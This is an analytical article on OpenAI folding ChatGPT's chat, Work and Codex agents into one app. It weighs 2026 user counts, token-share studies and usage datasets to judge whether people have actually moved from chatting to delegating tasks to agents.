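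The difference in user numbers is weak evidence for this, since Codex began as a tool for programmers and would have had fewer users even if it had been simpler. The comparison with Apple is more persuasive, but most people know whether they are editing a holiday video or a feature film, whereas the woman with the electricity bill does not know which version of ChatGPT she needs.

Troughton-Smith wanted separation for a different reason. He did not want his chats anywhere near his work, and better software would not change that. Someone who shares a screen in a meeting may feel the same about a sidebar that lists a medical question between two budgets. OpenAI says that since 30 October people have been able to stay signed in to two accounts in the phone app and switch between them, with separate chats, memory and settings. This separates home from work more thoroughly than the tabs did, but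 a second account may need a second subscription.

### Anthropic's and Microsoft's arrangements

Anthropic moved to a single view before OpenAI did. In July its desktop app, like OpenAI's, had separate places for conversation, office work and code. Anthropic had also just brought Cowork to the web and phones, and The Decoder thought this was probably because it knew ChatGPT Work was coming. In September it combined Cowork with Claude's ordinary chat but kept Claude Code separate. Users can now reach Claude's documents, small apps and design tool from one place, without guessing which section will give the best result.

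OpenAI's November plan follows the same division. Keeping the coding agent separate makes sense because a developer reviewing a change needs the project's files, the commands the agent ran and its test results, while most people who ask for a budget presentation only want the slides and the figures behind them. Neither company has reached Brockman's "zero tabs", but the remaining choice in both products is between coding and other work. Users are more likely to get that choice right because most people know whether they are writing software.

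Microsoft relies more on the program a person already has open. It has built its Copilot assistant into Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and also offers it as a separate chat app. Someone who opens Copilot beside a spreadsheet has shown which file they mean and roughly what kind of result they want, so the assistant has less to infer. This works less well for a job that moves from an inbox to a spreadsheet to a presentation, the kind of work OpenAI and Anthropic intended for their agents. OpenAI also offers ChatGPT inside the same three Office programs, so its customers can start from either the document or the chat box.

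## Whether users have moved from chat to agents

By the end of September 2026, about one in 34 of ChatGPT's weekly users was using its agents, Codex and ChatGPT Work. In June, before OpenAI launched Work, Codex had about one user for every 180 ChatGPT users. Agents were gaining users much faster than ChatGPT as a whole, but nearly everyone still used ChatGPT only to chat. This contradicts a senior OpenAI employee's claim to the Financial Times that "chat is dead", if the claim was about how many people chat.

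### What "chat is dead" could mean

In the remarks Siegler quotes, both executives who spoke to the newspaper on the record expected people to keep talking to an AI, not to stop, as the phrase literally implies. OpenAI also seems to expect conversation to continue, since it gave free users unlimited text chats in August and let some subscribers text their dots in October.

The employee may have meant that people will keep chatting, but mainly to direct agents. This reading best fits the executives' remarks and the products. A Work user describes the result she wants in ordinary sentences, answers the agent's questions and asks for changes.

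Programmers seem to talk to Codex in much the same way. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of Codex use, found that the first message in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to request work that would take an experienced person over an hour. People apparently assign the large task first and then discuss corrections.

The phrase could also be about money. The Financial Times described the overhaul as recasting the chatbot "as a route to higher-margin products", and OpenAI's plans and pricing support this reading. But many people pay for ChatGPT without using its agents, so chat probably still brings in substantial revenue.

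### The user counts

OpenAI has published enough rounded figures to track the agents' share through 2026. The agent figures cover only Codex until July, and both Codex and Work after that.

| Date in 2026 | Weekly users of agents | Weekly users of ChatGPT | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late February | 1.6 million | 900 million | 0.2% |
| Early June | 5 million | About 900 million | 0.6% |
| 21 July | 10 million | Nearly 1 billion | 1% |
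| 21 August | 20 million | Just over 1 billion | About 2% |
| 29 September | 35 million | 1.2 billion | 2.9% |

The February figure for Codex comes from OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone*. When OpenAI launched Work on 9 July, it said more than 1 million people were using Codex for work outside software development. OpenAI then announced a new milestone for the combined count every day or two. The count reached 9 million on 16 July and 10 million by 21 July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) and the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026).

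Sottiaux confirmed the 20 million in August, according to 虎嗅网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026). The latest two figures come from OpenAI's developer conference on 29 September, which 新浪网 covered in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

ChatGPT seemed to have stopped growing before the redesign. In late June, The Decoder wrote that ChatGPT's user numbers had stalled at around 900 million. The Information reported on 28 July that it was close to 1 billion weekly users, seven months after OpenAI's target date. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) called the delay the first real sign that even the leader in consumer AI was falling short of its own forecasts.

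Growth then picked up. ChatGPT had taken five months to add its previous 100 million weekly users, but it added about 200 million in the two months to the end of September. Unlimited free chats began in early August, so ordinary chat may have contributed as much to this growth as agents did. Consumer product lead Adam Fry repeated the 1.2 billion figure on 2 November, according to Sacra, and OpenAI was still using it in early December. Growth may have slowed again, although "more than 1.2 billion" could also describe a total tens of millions higher.

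The number of people who used ChatGPT without its agents also rose, from about 990 million in late July to 1,165 million in late September. Agents gained 25 million users in that time, fewer than the number of people who started chatting or returned to it.

### What the counts measure

Both sets of figures come from OpenAI. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts people as active ChatGPT users if they sent a message in the previous seven days. 虎嗅网 pointed out that in July OpenAI did not explain what made someone an active user of Codex or Work. Someone who tries Work once may therefore count the same as someone who uses it all week.

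OpenAI's total user count probably includes agent users, as it must for their percentage of the total to make sense. CTV News noted that OpenAI's announcement of 1 billion users covered ChatGPT, Codex and Work together, and in September OpenAI wrote of "our collective 1.2B weekly users".

Moving users of the old Codex app into the new ChatGPT app should not have raised the count, though some observers suspected it had, because those users were already among the 5 million. Some ChatGPT users probably did inflate it by typing ordinary questions into Work while Chat was hard to find in the new desktop app. But OpenAI fixed that within a week, and the count doubled between 21 July and 21 August, so such mistakes can't explain most of the increase.

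OpenAI also gave users of its agents unusually generous terms that month. It reset everyone's usage allowance at several milestones and suspended the five-hour limit on Plus, Business and Pro. It offered $100 in Codex credits to the first 10,000 people who explained what they liked about GPT-5.6 Sol or why they had switched to it.

These offers probably affected the amount of use more than the number of users. People who have run out of allowance are already counted as users that week, so a reset lets them do more but doesn't raise the count. The credits could reach at most one in 1,000 of the 10 million users. After the five-hour limit returned to Plus in late August, the agents gained another 15 million users in five weeks, though OpenAI gave out further resets in September.

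Use of OpenAI's agents rose about 2.5 times in the week after it released GPT-5.6 and Work on the same day. Some of the new users may have wanted the better model and had little interest in a new way of working, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth came from the agents themselves.

One outside estimate shows slower growth. TickerTrends, a data-tracking firm cited by 虎嗅网, estimated that Codex grew 20.8% in the four weeks to 10 August, four times as fast as Claude Code. OpenAI's combined count rose by about a quarter in one week in mid-July. If TickerTrends tracked only Codex, Work could account for the difference.

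Counting everyone in Codex, and no one in Chat, as an agent user is also imprecise. In the week before 11 June, according to Johnston and colleagues, 21.9% of ChatGPT's responses used at least one outside tool, such as a web search, while 39.7% of Codex's responses used none. People can use Codex just to chat, for example by asking what an error message means, and a ChatGPT conversation that sets off a search and a calculation gives the user a little of what an agent does. Chat has since gained more tools, including parallel agents for Pro subscribers, so the overlap has probably grown.

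### People who pay without using agents

In early December, OpenAI told reporters that more than 100 million of ChatGPT's weekly users were paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays Bloomberg. That is about one in 12, compared with about one in 15 in February, when OpenAI had 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million business users.

The agents had 35 million weekly users in September, some of them on free plans. Even if all of them had paid, they would have been about a third of the 100 million paying users. The number of agent users has probably grown since then, but it would have had to nearly triple in two months to include everyone who pays. So tens of millions of people seem to pay for ChatGPT and do nothing in a typical week that OpenAI counts as agent use. A few of them may start an agent once a month and find that worth the subscription.

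Agents could account for a much larger share of revenue than of users, because companies spend far more on a developer's use of Codex than a Plus subscriber pays. The business figures support the senior employee's claim if it meant that OpenAI's growth will come from agents, but the many subscribers are evidence against it if it meant that chat no longer makes money.

### Agent use by plan and occupation

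Johnston and colleagues compared Codex with ChatGPT in the four weeks before 11 June, which was a month before the redesign. They used automated classifiers to sort the requests, so that no researcher had to read them. They divided users into people on personal plans, people at organisations with Business or Enterprise plans, and OpenAI staff.

| Users | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of the text generated |
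|---|---|---|
| Personal plans | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

The last column measures output tokens, and the gap between the two columns is large. On personal plans, the average Codex user generated about 20 times as much text in Codex as the average ChatGPT user did in ChatGPT. At organisations, it was about 10 times as much. Measured by volume of text, organisations had mostly moved to agents by June, but more than four in five of their users didn't use Codex that month.

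The same pattern appears within occupations. At organisations where job titles were available, the average engineer produced 26.8% of their tokens with Codex, but Codex accounted for 88.3% of all engineers' tokens. For legal staff, the figures were 1.9% and 17.6%.

Suppose one engineer in a team of ten uses only Codex and generates 90,000 tokens, while the other nine use only ChatGPT and generate 1,000 each. Codex's share of each engineer's tokens averages 10%, but Codex produces 91% of the team's tokens. A headline about how far engineers have moved to agents could use either number.

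Token counts also exaggerate the agents' contribution. An agent may write a long script to calculate a total that a chat reply would give in one sentence. Virtualization Review (2026) cautions that output tokens are not the same as completed work, better work or economic value.

Non-developers took up Codex faster than developers did, but from a very small base. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the number of non-developers using Codex grew 137-fold on personal plans and 189-fold at organisations between August 2025 and June 2026. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) cites OpenAI data in which data analysis was the fastest-growing task among these knowledge workers, up 110% in a week. That rate would mean about 19-fold growth in four weeks, so it probably won't last.

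People also gave Codex larger jobs. In December 2025, 35.4% of active users on personal plans made at least one request that would take an experienced person an hour or more. By May 2026, 70.2% did. The share who requested at least eight hours' work rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. A model estimated these times from a random sample of 0.1% of personal accounts whose owners allowed OpenAI to train on their data. OpenAI calls the estimates directional.

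The measure also rises when people use Codex more often. If one request in 100 is long, a person who makes 10 requests in a month has about a 10% chance of making at least one long request, and a person who makes 100 has a 63% chance. Some of the increase may therefore come from more frequent use, without any change in the kind of work people delegate.

Most customers were not supervising several agents at once, the way of working that OpenAI describes as the future. In the week the researchers examined, about two-thirds of Codex users outside the company never ran two tasks at the same time. Among OpenAI's staff, only 10.7% kept to one task at a time, and 28.6% ran at least five at once.

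The Next Web objected that every statistic in the paper comes from OpenAI, which has a financial incentive to promote Codex. All six authors list an affiliation with the company, and its finance chief was among those who reviewed the paper. But the finding that fewer than 1% of people on personal plans used Codex is unflattering to OpenAI, which makes it more believable.

### What people ask ChatGPT for

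The best-known study of ChatGPT's use is out of date. Chatterji and colleagues published it in 2025, and its data end that June, before OpenAI had a desktop app for Codex. According to a summary, *What ChatGPT Users Want*, people asked for information more often than for writing, code or other output. Practical guidance was the most common request, at 28.3% of messages, and personal use was growing faster than work use.

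OpenAI now publishes updates to this research as a public dataset called Signals. The sample covers roughly 1.5 million conversations between July 2024 and March 2026, according to MFour's *OpenAI Signals*, and OpenAI has since extended the data to September. A classifier labels a message "asking" if the user wants information or clarification, "doing" if the user wants ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task, and "expressing" if the user shares a view or feeling without wanting either.

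In August, OpenAI announced new Signals results in *From asking to doing* (2026). People were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it, and outside work "asking" remained the largest category. This comparison is between work and non-work use and doesn't show a change over time, although the title suggests one. "Doing" also includes requests that don't require an agent, such as making an email more polite, which ChatGPT has been able to do since 2022.

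The same release shows that image features can change how people use Chat. Messages about making, analysing or finding images and other media reached 7.8% of the total after OpenAI released Images 2.0 in April, but they were still less common than messages about practical guidance, writing or information.

Signals covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans but excludes Codex and company accounts, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026). Agents are most common in the products and accounts it excludes. If an accountant moved all her work to Codex, she would no longer be counted, and the remaining messages would look more like casual chat than before.

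A separate analysis of more than 800,000 messages from Americans found that 16.8% of work-related messages concerned tasks associated with someone else's occupation. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) gives the example of a small-business owner who reviews a contract. A good answer may be all she needs for that review, though she might later ask an agent to collect all her contracts and list the renewal dates.

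Researchers outside OpenAI can avoid relying on its choice of data by asking people to donate their conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) did this in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and classified each conversation by its purpose, its topic and how the person engaged with the model. Donors may differ from other users, but the method lets researchers break down broad categories such as "practical guidance", which could include both fixing a tap and planning a career.

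### Whether people want answers or want things done

Much of what people ask ChatGPT for, such as an explanation of photosynthesis, leaves nothing to delegate once they have the answer. That may help explain why OpenAI's earlier agents found few users. Meanwhile, OpenAI reported in the spring that the use of search in ChatGPT had nearly tripled in a year.

People who come to rely on ChatGPT may want more conversation with it. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of participants' own chats, found that people raised a wider range of topics over time, including health and mental health. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a bad week may trust it a great deal without having a task for it to do. The study was published in February, so its chats come largely from earlier years.

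The counterargument is that people's habits depend on what their tools can do, and most people have never had a capable agent. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's own staff. Until August 2025, the average employee generated less than 10% of their tokens with Codex. The legal and recruiting departments barely used it in January 2026, but Codex's share of their tokens reached about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month. These were the same people in the same jobs, and many were not programmers.

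But the staff had other reasons to change. They could use the agents without limits, their employer ran training sessions, and their colleagues could show them what worked. Other companies also had access to Codex but adopted it far less. Johnston and colleagues conclude that adoption depends on access to files, managers' expectations, workers' skills and ways of checking the results, as well as on the model. A bakery owner with a free account and a small usage allowance has few of these advantages.

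OpenAI's data on new users offer weaker support. Six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. But the task count is cumulative, so it never falls and includes kinds of task that a person tried only once.

The figures show that people still chat and that agents spread well beyond programmers in 2026. They don't measure how many people would use an agent if it were as easy to reach as Chat, because OpenAI has limited Work on the web and phones to paying users, leaving people who use ChatGPT free on a phone little choice but to stay with Chat.

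Merging Chat and Work could make agents easier to find, but it will also make agent use harder to measure. If both kinds of request go into the same box, a count of weekly users will include people who want a recipe as well as people who want a year of invoices sorted. It would be more useful to count how many people let ChatGPT complete a task in their files or accounts, and how many of them do so again three months later.
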